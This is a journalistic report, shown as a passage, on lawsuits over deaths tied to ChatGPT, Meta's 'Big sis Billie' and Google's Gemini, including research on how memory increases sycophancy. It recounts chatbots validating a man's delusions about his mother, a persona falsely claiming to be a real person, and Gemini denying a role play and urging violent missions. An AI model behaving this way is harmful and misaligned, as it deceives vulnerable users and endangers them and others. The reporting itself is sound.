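| Zane Shamblin | Documented: over four and a half hours | His own estimate: sixteen hours on AI apps | Documented: 21 months, with personal conversations from early 2024 |
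| Amaurie Lacey | Unknown | Unknown | Reported: a month of talk about suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | Alleged: hours on his last day | Unknown | Alleged: months |
| Joe Ceccanti | Unknown | Alleged: compulsive use | Alleged: years, with a change in April 2025 |

Only Zane's case has good evidence of a very long session. More of the cases involve months of use, but many people use ChatGPT for months without coming to harm.

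The distinction also affects what a company could do. A reminder to take a break after an hour targets the single session, and a daily limit would target heavy use, but neither resets the context. One of Zane's chats, which ChatGPT titled "Random Realizations Be Like", ran from May 31 to July 4. He could close it and return the next day, and the context would still include as much of the old conversation as fit in the window. Safeguard decay depends on that accumulated text, so it can affect someone who never talks for more than twenty minutes at a time. Starting a new chat would clear most of the text, but cross-conversation memory brings some of it back.

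Time of day may also matter. Zane's last session took place between midnight and dawn. He had been drinking, and his family and friends were probably asleep. Adam Raine, too, often used ChatGPT after two in the morning. At those hours a user may be unable to reach anyone, so the chatbot's crisis handling matters more and a suggestion to call a friend is less useful.

### The coordinated proceeding

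The seven suits are now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), a California proceeding in which one judge handles the shared pretrial work for cases from different counties. The cases remain separate, and each family still has to prove what caused its own loss. The Shamblins were the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. They use the accusation to support a negligence claim, not as a criminal charge.

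The seven plaintiffs asked to coordinate their cases with the Raines' and argued that all eight involved the same model, the same features, and harm that arose in or after April 2025. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which had brought a separate suit, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, and included four later cases, for a total of twelve. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* lists Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego among the counties where the cases began. The order came with a pause that also delayed the Raines, who had sued more than two months before the seven.

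There were about two dozen cases by a hearing on July 24. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. In their original request, the lawyers had estimated that preparing eight cases would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath.

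Tech Justice Law announced three more suits on October 16. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's admission about long conversations. His father alleges that when Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the logs match his account, the company's later changes did not protect Mathias.

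By December 1 the count had reached 33, and The San Francisco Focal reported that the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. If Schulman accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, the families would lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence. The case brought by Zane's parents would then depend on what a careful company would have done during a four-and-a-half-hour conversation with a man who had said near the start that he intended to die.

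## Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams: memory that carried a delusion forward

On August 5, 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, discovered that Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the house they shared. Soelberg had spent months talking to ChatGPT about people, including his mother, who he believed were watching and poisoning him. Adams never used ChatGPT. First County Bank represents her estate and joined the Raines in opposing coordination of the California suits.

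Most of the public evidence comes from Soelberg, who posted videos of himself scrolling through his chats. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on nearly 23 hours of these videos and 72 pages of police reports, but not on the full chat log, which Adams's estate alleges OpenAI has refused to hand over. Lawyers and reporters chose the excerpts in the earlier cases, but Soelberg chose these himself, and he presumably preferred replies that agreed with him. So although the videos are good evidence of ChatGPT's worst replies, they don't reliably show how often it disagreed with him.

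### Months of suspicion

Soelberg's troubles began long before he used a chatbot. He had worked for Netscape, Yahoo and EarthLink, and moved in with his mother, Suzanne Adams, after a divorce in 2018. Police reports from then on describe alcoholism, suicide attempts and threats to harm himself or others. He had been out of work since 2021, and Adams told friends that she wanted him to move out.

Soelberg first posted about AI in October 2024, when he compared several chatbots. That December he told a childhood friend, Mike Schmitt, that he had a "connection to the divine", and he ended the friendship when Schmitt would not accept this. He therefore held at least one grandiose belief well before May 2025, when his chats became increasingly delusional, according to The Wall Street Journal.

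That month he asked ChatGPT to help him find signs that someone had tapped his phone, and it told him he was right to feel watched. It claimed to find references to his mother and a demonic symbol in a Chinese food receipt. When he wrote that his mother and her friend had put a drug in his car's air vents, it said it believed him. When he asked for an objective assessment of his mental state, ChatGPT produced a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion "near zero". Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who reviewed the accounts for the newspaper, said "psychosis thrives when reality stops pushing back".

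The exchange about a printer is the most worrying because ChatGPT did more than agree with Soelberg. He suspected the printer he shared with his mother because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him to unplug it, move it to another room and watch her reaction. If she got angry, it told him to "document the time, words, and intensity". Most people would be annoyed if someone took away their printer, so the test was likely to make her look guilty. ChatGPT also explained away her possible innocence by saying she was protecting something "whether complicit or unaware".

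The public chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing Adams or himself, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). He did talk about being with the chatbot in the afterlife, and it replied that it would be with him "to the last breath and beyond".

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional. In the public chats, the reporters found that ChatGPT had suggested he contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning. Both sides can cite that reply, because it directed him to people who might have noticed that he was ill but also treated the poisoning as real. The full log would show whether ChatGPT ever gave him better advice.

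### Two estates, two lawsuits

Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft in San Francisco on December 11, 2025. Collins and colleagues describe it as the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot against Microsoft. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Its central claim about the chats is that ChatGPT taught Soelberg he "could trust no one in his life — except ChatGPT itself". OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised to review the filings, much as it had after the Shamblins sued, but did not address the merits. The suit is listed among the coordinated cases in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

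Eighteen days later, Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court. In Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the estate's lawyers blame a combination of two features, alleging that ChatGPT's memory accumulated his thoughts and feelings over time while its sycophancy validated them. They also fault OpenAI for failing to recognise patterns typical of paranoid psychosis and for not ending conversations that put an identifiable person at risk.

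The estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, concedes that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. This fits the police records and makes it fairly plausible that the chatbot worsened an existing illness, as she claims. Her claim that the deaths would not have happened without his relationship with ChatGPT is much harder to prove, because he had attempted suicide in 2019.

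In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside when a similar case is pending in state court. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13. He reasoned that the state case might not resolve the federal one, because a product could encourage violence toward Adams without encouraging Soelberg's suicide, and OpenAI could have known about one risk but not the other. Seeborg decided only that the two cases could run at the same time and did not rule on the claims themselves, although Hagens Berman lists the ruling as a denied motion to dismiss.

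### How ChatGPT's memory works

OpenAI began testing cross-conversation memory in February 2024 and released it to free and paying users that September, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The first version used "saved memories", short notes stored separately from the chats. A user can ask ChatGPT to remember something, or it can pick up details itself. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. This protects privacy, but for someone like Soelberg, the notes could leave out his suicide attempts and keep his theories.

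On April 10, 2025, OpenAI added a second kind of memory, called "chat history", which draws on all of a person's past conversations. Plus and Pro subscribers got it first, and free users got a lighter version from June 3. ChatGPT gathers what OpenAI calls "insights" from past chats, which it can update over time, rather than giving the model every old transcript.

In the simplest design, the software pastes the whole list of stored notes into the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. If *M* is the list and *q* is the user's new message, the model receives

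*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*],

where ∥ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report that current assistants usually work this way, judging by system prompts that users have extracted. Other systems search the store and insert only notes that seem relevant to the new message. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its current help page, describes a selective approach, in which ChatGPT looks for past context when that is likely to improve the reply. In either design, a note reaches the model as ordinary text, and the model can easily treat it as an established fact.

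Memory appears to be on by default, since OpenAI's 2025 announcement refers to users who had "opted out", and the Raines and the Shamblins also allege this. Users can read and delete saved memories or turn the feature off. But deleting a chat does not delete the memories ChatGPT saved from it, so a user who wants to remove something has to delete both. In the current version, users can also read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though OpenAI warns that it may leave things out. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source.

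These controls work for someone who notices a mistake. Soelberg believed what he had told ChatGPT, so he had no reason to correct it.

One of Soelberg's screen captures seems to show his list of saved memories, which describes "Bobby Zenith", his name for the chatbot, as a friendly man in a backward cap. The best evidence therefore shows that the memory feature preserved the persona. It probably stored some of his suspicions too, since he wrote about them for months, but neither The Wall Street Journal nor the lawyers' public accounts quote a saved note about his mother. The reporters also could not tell whether he had turned on chat history.

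Soelberg's chats became more delusional in May, a few weeks after OpenAI introduced chat history, but the timing doesn't establish that the feature was responsible. OpenAI had also released an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o in April, which it soon withdrew, and his illness may have been getting worse anyway.

### From a suspicion to a premise

An invented example shows how memory could strengthen a false belief. A man tells a chatbot that a letter arrived already open, and that he suspects his sister, who has a key to his flat. The chatbot replies that sorting machines often tear envelopes. The software then saves only the line "User's sister opens his mail," which states his suspicion as fact and leaves out the innocent explanation.

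On Friday he starts a new chat and asks why his bank card has not arrived, without mentioning his sister. The model receives Monday's note along with the question and answers that she may have taken the card, since she opens his mail. He could easily take this for independent confirmation, though the chatbot has only repeated his own guess. If the software then saves "Sister may have taken bank card", the model will receive two notes against her with his next question.

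A better note would record who believed what: "On Monday the user suspected his sister of opening a letter. There was no evidence, and a machine may have torn it." This note would be longer, but it would give the model information that casts doubt on the accusation.

### Does stored context make chatbots more agreeable?

Researchers have tested this on ordinary users and invented ones, though not on people with delusions. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks, and each student sent an average of 90 queries. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by forum members. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

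Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chats, and with a short memory profile that a model had distilled from those chats. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
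| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile increased sycophancy far more than the complete chats it came from, even though the chats contain more information about the user. The prompt that delivered the profile also told the model to personalise its reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information. They built their own memory system because companies do not let outsiders test the commercial ones directly. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that the effect is avoidable, at least in this test.

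A newer experiment points to what the notes leave out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief or a bad moral principle. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. For questions the model had answered correctly without any context, they measured how often it switched to the wrong answer that the user's belief favoured.

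On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation. When it had notes from a memory system instead, it switched 41.2% of the time with Mem0 and 34.3% and 18.1% with the other two. On science and medicine, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to keep snippets of what the user said and discard the context that corrected it.

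Their follow-up tests are more relevant to Soelberg. When the chatbot in the first conversation criticised the user's moral view instead of supporting it, the later error rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. So a chatbot's objection may have little effect on later chats unless the user takes back the claim, which a person with a fixed delusion is unlikely to do. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, with no loss of factual recall.

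Even one misleading remark in a chatbot's memory can change its answer. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. The remark increased the sycophancy rate most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 24.3% to 52.3%.

The highest failure rates come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who gave 18 models stored notes about a user, followed by a neutral question. On the questions designed to test sycophancy, the median model failed 97.8% of the time. GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, failed 88% of the time, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%. These figures greatly overstate how often memory distorts an everyday reply, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that would make models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three attempts was sycophantic.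 But failures fell substantially when they removed the notes, so memory caused much of the problem.

Evidence about people with delusions is observational. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chat histories of 19 people. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them lasted longer. The strongest influence sustaining the delusions was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This effect fits the Soelberg case, but it can occur within a single long chat, so it doesn't show that memory across conversations was necessary.

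The experiments make it plausible that memory helped maintain Soelberg's beliefs, but they can't show how much it mattered. He kept repeating his suspicions, and ChatGPT might have agreed with them each time even without any notes.

### When memory could protect someone

A chatbot without memory also poses a risk, because it treats the twentieth report of a poisoning as if it were the first. A doctor or a friend who had heard all twenty would probably see a pattern. Bensal and colleagues also found that accurate notes can help. When a user had expressed a correct moral view, memory systems led models that had answered wrongly to switch to the right answer in 72–87% of cases.

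The "safety summaries" that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 are an attempt to use memory in this way. In OpenAI's tests across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 52% with the summaries when the danger was to someone else. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, according to OpenAI. Accuracy matters because a summary that recorded "user's mother is poisoning him" as a fact would repeat the original problem. OpenAI can use safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations even if a user has turned memory off.

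It is unclear whether these summaries would have protected Adams. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but in the public chats Soelberg described himself as the victim and threatened nobody. OpenAI's human reviewers, who already handled threats against other people, would have had the same difficulty. A useful system would have to recognise other signs of danger, such as a user repeatedly accusing the same person of spying on him and trying to kill him.

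### The six features in this case

| Feature | Judgement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Documented | "Bobby", a loyal friend he named himself |
| Memory | Partly documented | Saved the persona; whether it saved the delusions is alleged |
| Session length and frequency | Alleged | Hundreds of hours over several months; session lengths unknown |
| Isolation before use | Unclear | Divorced and out of work, but lived with his mother |
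| Isolation during use | Alleged | Growing emotional dependence on ChatGPT |
| Discouraged from telling others | Partly documented | Replies made his mother a suspect; no quoted advice to hide anything from her |
| Access by minors | Absent | He was 56 |
| Visibility to others | Documented | He posted many chats publicly; his mother allegedly did not know what they said about her |
| Crisis handling | Disputed | Emergency services suggested for the supposed poisoning; the parties disagree about other referrals |

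Soelberg did not live alone, so the isolation that matters in his case is how ChatGPT affected whom he could confide in. ChatGPT had advised Adam Raine not to open up to his mother. It gave Soelberg no such advice in the published chats, but it repeatedly supported his belief that Adams was spying on him and had tried to poison him. That belief would have made him unlikely to ask her whether he seemed unwell.

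In the earlier cases, families found the chats only after a death, but Soelberg uploaded more than 60 videos in July 2025 alone, most of them showing his conversations with ChatGPT. Making the chats public did not protect Adams, and privately alerting his family might have been risky. Adams lived with him and would have been an obvious person to contact, but if he had learned that OpenAI was writing to her about him, he could have taken it as proof of the conspiracy.

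## Thongbue Wongbandue and Jonathan Gavalas: adults who took a persona for a person

Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions were mostly about the people around him, but in two other cases from 2025, the false belief was about the chatbot itself. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, died in March after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a character on Facebook Messenger that had told him it was real. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, of Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide in October after about two months of talking to Google's Gemini. His father alleges that Gemini convinced him it was his conscious AI wife and that he had a secret mission to free it.

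Wongbandue thought Billie was a woman with an apartment in New York. Gavalas knew he was talking to an AI but, by his father's account, believed it was conscious and loved him. Meta wrote Billie's persona and put it in an app where people message their friends, while Gemini is a general assistant that Gavalas first used for shopping, writing and travel plans.

### An invitation from Billie

In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed Wongbandue's case for Reuters from interviews with his family and the full transcript of his chats, which is only about a thousand words long.

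Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to work in a kitchen. Outside his immediate family, he socialised mainly on Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

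Wongbandue's first message to Billie was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. In later messages, many of them garbled, he called Billie his sister and said that he had had a stroke, was confused and liked it. Horwitz found that he never asked for romantic role play, though he did promise "a wonderful time", which a model could have taken for flirting. Billie said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". When he suggested that they wait and meet first, it proposed coming to see him that weekend. He offered to visit Billie instead and asked repeatedly whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it answered. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a New York street address, an apartment number and a door code.

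On the morning of March 25, Wongbandue started packing to visit a friend in the city, where he had not lived for decades. Linda suspected that someone was luring him there to rob him. She put their daughter Julie on the phone, distracted him with an errand, got him talking to neighbours, and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police. According to Linda, the officers told her they couldn't stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8:45 that evening he jogged off towards the train station with a suitcase. He fell near a university car park about two miles away and died on March 28, after three days on life support.

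The family looked through his phone the day after the fall. Billie was at the top of his Messenger inbox, above his friends in Thailand, and Julie immediately recognised Billie as an AI.

The people around Wongbandue saw that he was in danger and spent a whole day trying to stop him, but they misunderstood the danger. They warned him about a stranger, when the most useful thing to tell him was that there was nobody to visit. That information was on the phone Linda had hidden, though he might not have believed them, since nothing else they tried had worked.

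Causation is easier to trace in Wongbandue's death than in the suicides. He had no other known reason to hurry to a train that night, so without the invitation he would almost certainly have stayed at home, though he could have fallen on some other evening. A company can easily foresee that a confused person may get hurt travelling to an address its chatbot made up, even if nobody at Meta could have predicted this particular accident.

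### Meta's character and Meta's rules

Users make most of the chatbots on Meta's platforms by customising a template. Meta itself created Billie in 2023 as one of 28 characters, gave it the face of the model Kendall Jenner and described it as "your ride-or-die older sister". It deleted those characters within a year but left a version of Billie on Messenger, using a picture of a different woman and the same opening message.

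Meta had presented Billie as a sister who gave advice, but Billie turned the conversation romantic. Four months after Wongbandue died, a Reuters reporter tested Billie and other Meta personas. They routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly refused, often suggested meeting in person, and claimed to be real people. Several characters behaved this way, so Billie's instructions are unlikely to be the main cause. A better explanation is the model the characters presumably shared, or the rules Meta trained it under.

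Horwitz obtained those rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff and contractors what chatbots could acceptably write. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also permitted false information, such as telling someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. It did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Billie could therefore tell Wongbandue it was real without breaking the standards, although they did not instruct it to lie.

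Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed romantic role play with children, which its spokesman Andy Stone called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". As of August 2025, it had not changed the provisions on false information or on romantic role play with adults, so none of the changes Horwitz reported would have protected Wongbandue.

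Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account or on the death. Although the family's complaint was not that Billie claimed to be Kendall Jenner, Meta did say that the chatbot "does not purport to be Kendall Jenner".

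Putting Billie in Messenger probably mattered as much as anything in its script. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that people have learned to treat direct messages as personal, which makes a chatbot there seem more human. Billie appeared in the same inbox as Wongbandue's friends in Thailand, who were also names and pictures in a list. He would have had to go looking for a chatbot on a separate companion app.

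### How Gemini became "Xia"

*Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, TIME, 2026) describes in detail the complaint that Gavalas's father, Joel, filed against Google. According to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, The Wall Street Journal has also seen chat transcripts, so the story does not rest entirely on the family's lawyers.

Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems, but he already had marital and legal troubles. In January 2025 police arrested him on a charge of domestic violence battery against his wife, who had asked for a divorce. He pleaded not guilty. In September he made a deal with prosecutors to have the case dropped if he took an anger management course, stayed away from his wife and had no access to weapons.

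Gavalas started using Gemini in August. His family alleges that within weeks it was telling him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign asset he should cut off. It allegedly pushed him to buy guns illegally and sent him on missions, including one to steal a medical mannequin that it described as its body. On September 29 he drove to a logistics hub near Miami airport with knives and tactical gear, under instructions to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses. The truck never came, and he went home. He died three days later. Gemini had described his death as "transference" to a future together, much as Eliza had promised the Belgian man paradise. When he wrote that he was afraid, it replied, "you are not choosing to die. You are choosing to arrive," according to the complaint as quoted by CBS News.

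None of the reported allegations suggest that Google wrote a wife for Gemini to play, so Xia must have developed during the conversations. Gavalas's framing probably came first. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the divorce was one reason Gavalas began having more intimate conversations with Gemini, and before long he was calling it Xia. If a man writes to Xia as his wife, a wife's answer fits the conversation better than a shopping assistant's, so the model is likely to answer as a wife unless its training makes it drop the role.

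Each reply then limits what the next one can plausibly be. When Gavalas sent a photo of an SUV's licence plate, Gemini claimed to be "running it now", linked the car to "the Miami operation" and told him that agents had followed him home. It almost certainly made this up, since nothing in the reports suggests that it could search vehicle registrations, but a match is the obvious next event in a spy story. The story could also continue despite the missing truck, which most people would take as a sign that none of it was true. In a thriller, a failed mission leads to another one, and the complaint describes several.

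Gavalas asked Gemini once, in August, whether they were in a role play. According to the complaint, Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". The denial fit the story so far, just as Billie's "I'm REAL" fit the story of a woman inviting a man to her apartment. Gemini's answer was arguably worse because it treated his doubt as a symptom.

Memory could have carried Xia from one chat to the next, as it seems to have done with Soelberg's "Bobby". Google made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Chow that this may have been a factor. *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide* quotes Edelson as saying that the chats "went haywire" exactly when Gemini got persistent memory.

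But the family also dates the change to when Gavalas began using Gemini Live, the voice feature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. He turned on several new features within days of each other, so both accounts can be right, and the timing can't show which feature mattered or whether he was becoming ill anyway. Google could narrow this down by checking which chats drew on memory and which were spoken.

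Soelberg's "Bobby" and Zane Shamblin's "Byte" developed in ChatGPT in a similar way, so the problem is not limited to Gemini. A company can edit or delete a persona it wrote, as Meta did with most of its 28 characters. Google had no character to delete and would have had to detect one forming.

### What voice adds

When Gavalas tried the voice feature Gemini Live, he wrote, "Holy shit, this is kind of creepy," and "You're way too real," according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). Chow reports that Google designed the feature to detect emotion in a user's voice and respond in kind.

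Typed words of love look the same whether a person or a program wrote them. Speech adds warmth, hesitation and timing, which until recently people heard only from other people. If the software also matches the speaker's mood, a frightened man hears a voice that seems to share his fear. Talking also takes less effort than typing, so it can fill time when someone is driving or lying in bed.

Safeguards that depend on a screen may also work less well in a spoken conversation. A person who has put the phone down won't see a small "AI" label and has to pick the phone up again to tap a hotline link. Google has not said publicly whether Gemini spoke its crisis referrals to Gavalas or displayed them.

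In the month-long ChatGPT trial, the voice groups did not end up significantly lonelier or more dependent than the text group, so voice may make little difference to most users. It could still matter for someone who is already developing a delusion. Voice also isn't necessary for this kind of mistake, because Wongbandue believed Billie was real from text alone.

### What a label can correct

A line at the top of Wongbandue's chat disclosed that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta says is meant to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. A healthy reader might realize that Meta was vouching for the account and not for a woman, but someone with Wongbandue's difficulties could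 easily take the check mark as proof that Billie was who it claimed to be.

More importantly, he asked whether the persona was real and got a false answer. A general notice does little to counter a direct, personal reply, especially one the reader hopes to hear. Julie Wongbandue thinks the truth "would probably have deterred him". That is plausible, since his repeated questions suggest he wasn't sure, but by that evening he was ignoring everyone he trusted. More frequent notices would not have fixed this either. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, and a thousand-word chat could end long before the first one was due.

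A better safeguard would be to make the character itself answer truthfully when asked whether it is a real person. Users who want fiction would be annoyed if the character broke off the role-play whenever the plot raised the question. But Wongbandue was not writing fiction; he had mentioned a stroke and confusion, and was asking for an address.

According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas it was "a fully-sentient ASI", short for artificial superintelligence. Each reminder that he was talking to an AI was compatible with that belief, so it would not have corrected him. He needed to hear that the agents, the truck and the missions were invented.

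### Google's answer and the lawsuit

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* offers sympathy to the family and says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and that it referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". The company adds that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, but that "AI models are not perfect". A spokesperson told TIME that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play.

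The hotline claim is probably true, as OpenAI's was in the Raine case. But Google's statement doesn't include the number of referrals or how Gemini continued after each one. A referral would count even if Gemini followed it with another mission.

The role-play argument is a serious one. If Gavalas set up a spy romance and Gemini played along, its replies look less like deception, and a reviewer reading a few of them might have taken them for a story. The strongest evidence against it in the complaint is the August exchange, in which Gavalas asked whether this was role play and Gemini said no. A user who asks that may no longer know, and once the chatbot says no, he is no longer knowingly taking part in a fiction. Google's published statement does not address that exchange. The full logs would show whether Gavalas or Gemini first introduced the love affair, the agents and the missions.

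The family also alleges that his messages about self-harm and violence triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, and that the company never restricted his account or intervened. As in the Raine case, both sides could be telling the truth, but here the danger extended to strangers, and a hotline does not protect a truck driver near Miami airport. It isn't clear from the public accounts how many of the flags came before September 29, which matters a lot for judging whether anyone could have acted in time.

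Joel Gavalas filed the 42-page complaint in federal court in California on March 4, 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. It accuses Google and its parent company Alphabet of faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) quotes the allegation that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". That allegation is about Google's purpose, and the press accounts cite no internal figures for it like those Chai published about its own app.

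Fortune (2026) notes that Edelson also represents the Raines and the heirs of Suzanne Adams. All three lawsuits describe a chatbot that set a user against a parent, so some of the similarity may come from what one legal team looks for. That can't explain all of it, because Soelberg posted his own chats about his mother.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the case, and that request was still pending in mid-July 2026. In its reply brief, summarised in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company argues that nobody can base an injury claim on a "hazard" in the words and ideas people exchange with a general-purpose AI model, or on "editorial judgments" about when Gemini should refuse to respond. It also invokes the First Amendment.

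The point about refusals is ambitious because, if deciding when to refuse is an editorial judgment, much of crisis handling would count as ideas rather than design under the distinction Judge Conway drew in the Character.AI case. Memory, voice and the handling of flags would be harder to describe as editorial, so the family's claims about those features may be safer than its claims about what Gemini wrote.

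### The six features in both cases

| Feature | Thongbue Wongbandue | Jonathan Gavalas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Documented: Meta's character, which told him it was real | Partly documented: Google concedes a role play; the conscious wife is alleged |
| Memory | Unknown, and hardly needed in so short a chat | Alleged: persistent memory began around the time the chats changed |
| Session length and frequency | Documented: about a thousand words in all | Alleged: heavy reliance within six weeks; session lengths unknown |
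| Isolation before use | Alleged: a smaller social life after his stroke, but a close family | Alleged: a difficult divorce |
| Isolation during use | Not alleged | Alleged: growing dependence on Gemini |
| Discouraged from telling others | No such advice in the published chats | Alleged: told to cut off his father |
| Access by minors | Absent | Absent |
| Visibility to others | Alleged to be lacking: family found the chats after his fall | Unknown |
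| Crisis handling | No response to his confusion in the published chats; he never mentioned suicide | Disputed: hotline referrals, but allegedly no action on 38 flags |

Wongbandue's chats are the clearest exception so far to the pattern of long use. A limit on session length would not have interrupted them, and safeguard decay can't explain replies that were flirtatious almost from the start. Ordinary crisis detection would also have missed him, because it looks for signs of suicide or violence and he was planning to visit a friend. To help him, a system would have had to detect that a confused man was asking a chatbot for its home address.

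## Deaths that do not fit the pattern

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Unlike most of the people in the earlier cases, he is not reported to have been ill, lonely or in some other trouble before a chatbot became important to him. His father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say that he was healthy and had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

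Two other ChatGPT users, Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan, did not want to die. Their parents allege that the two followed dangerous advice from ChatGPT about drugs and medication. Another user, Sophie Rottenberg, was suicidal, but ChatGPT repeatedly urged her to get help.

### Mathias Habib and the Stoics

Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to The San Francisco Focal. The conversations changed after he mentioned reading a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. His father, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT then acted as a philosophy mentor and raised existential ideas that Mathias had not asked about. The lawyers say these ideas persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom.

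In late March 2026 Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. His father alleges that the chatbot romanticised death, writing that ancient figures such as Seneca died in "classic Stoic fashion". On April 22 Mathias wrote that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped him.

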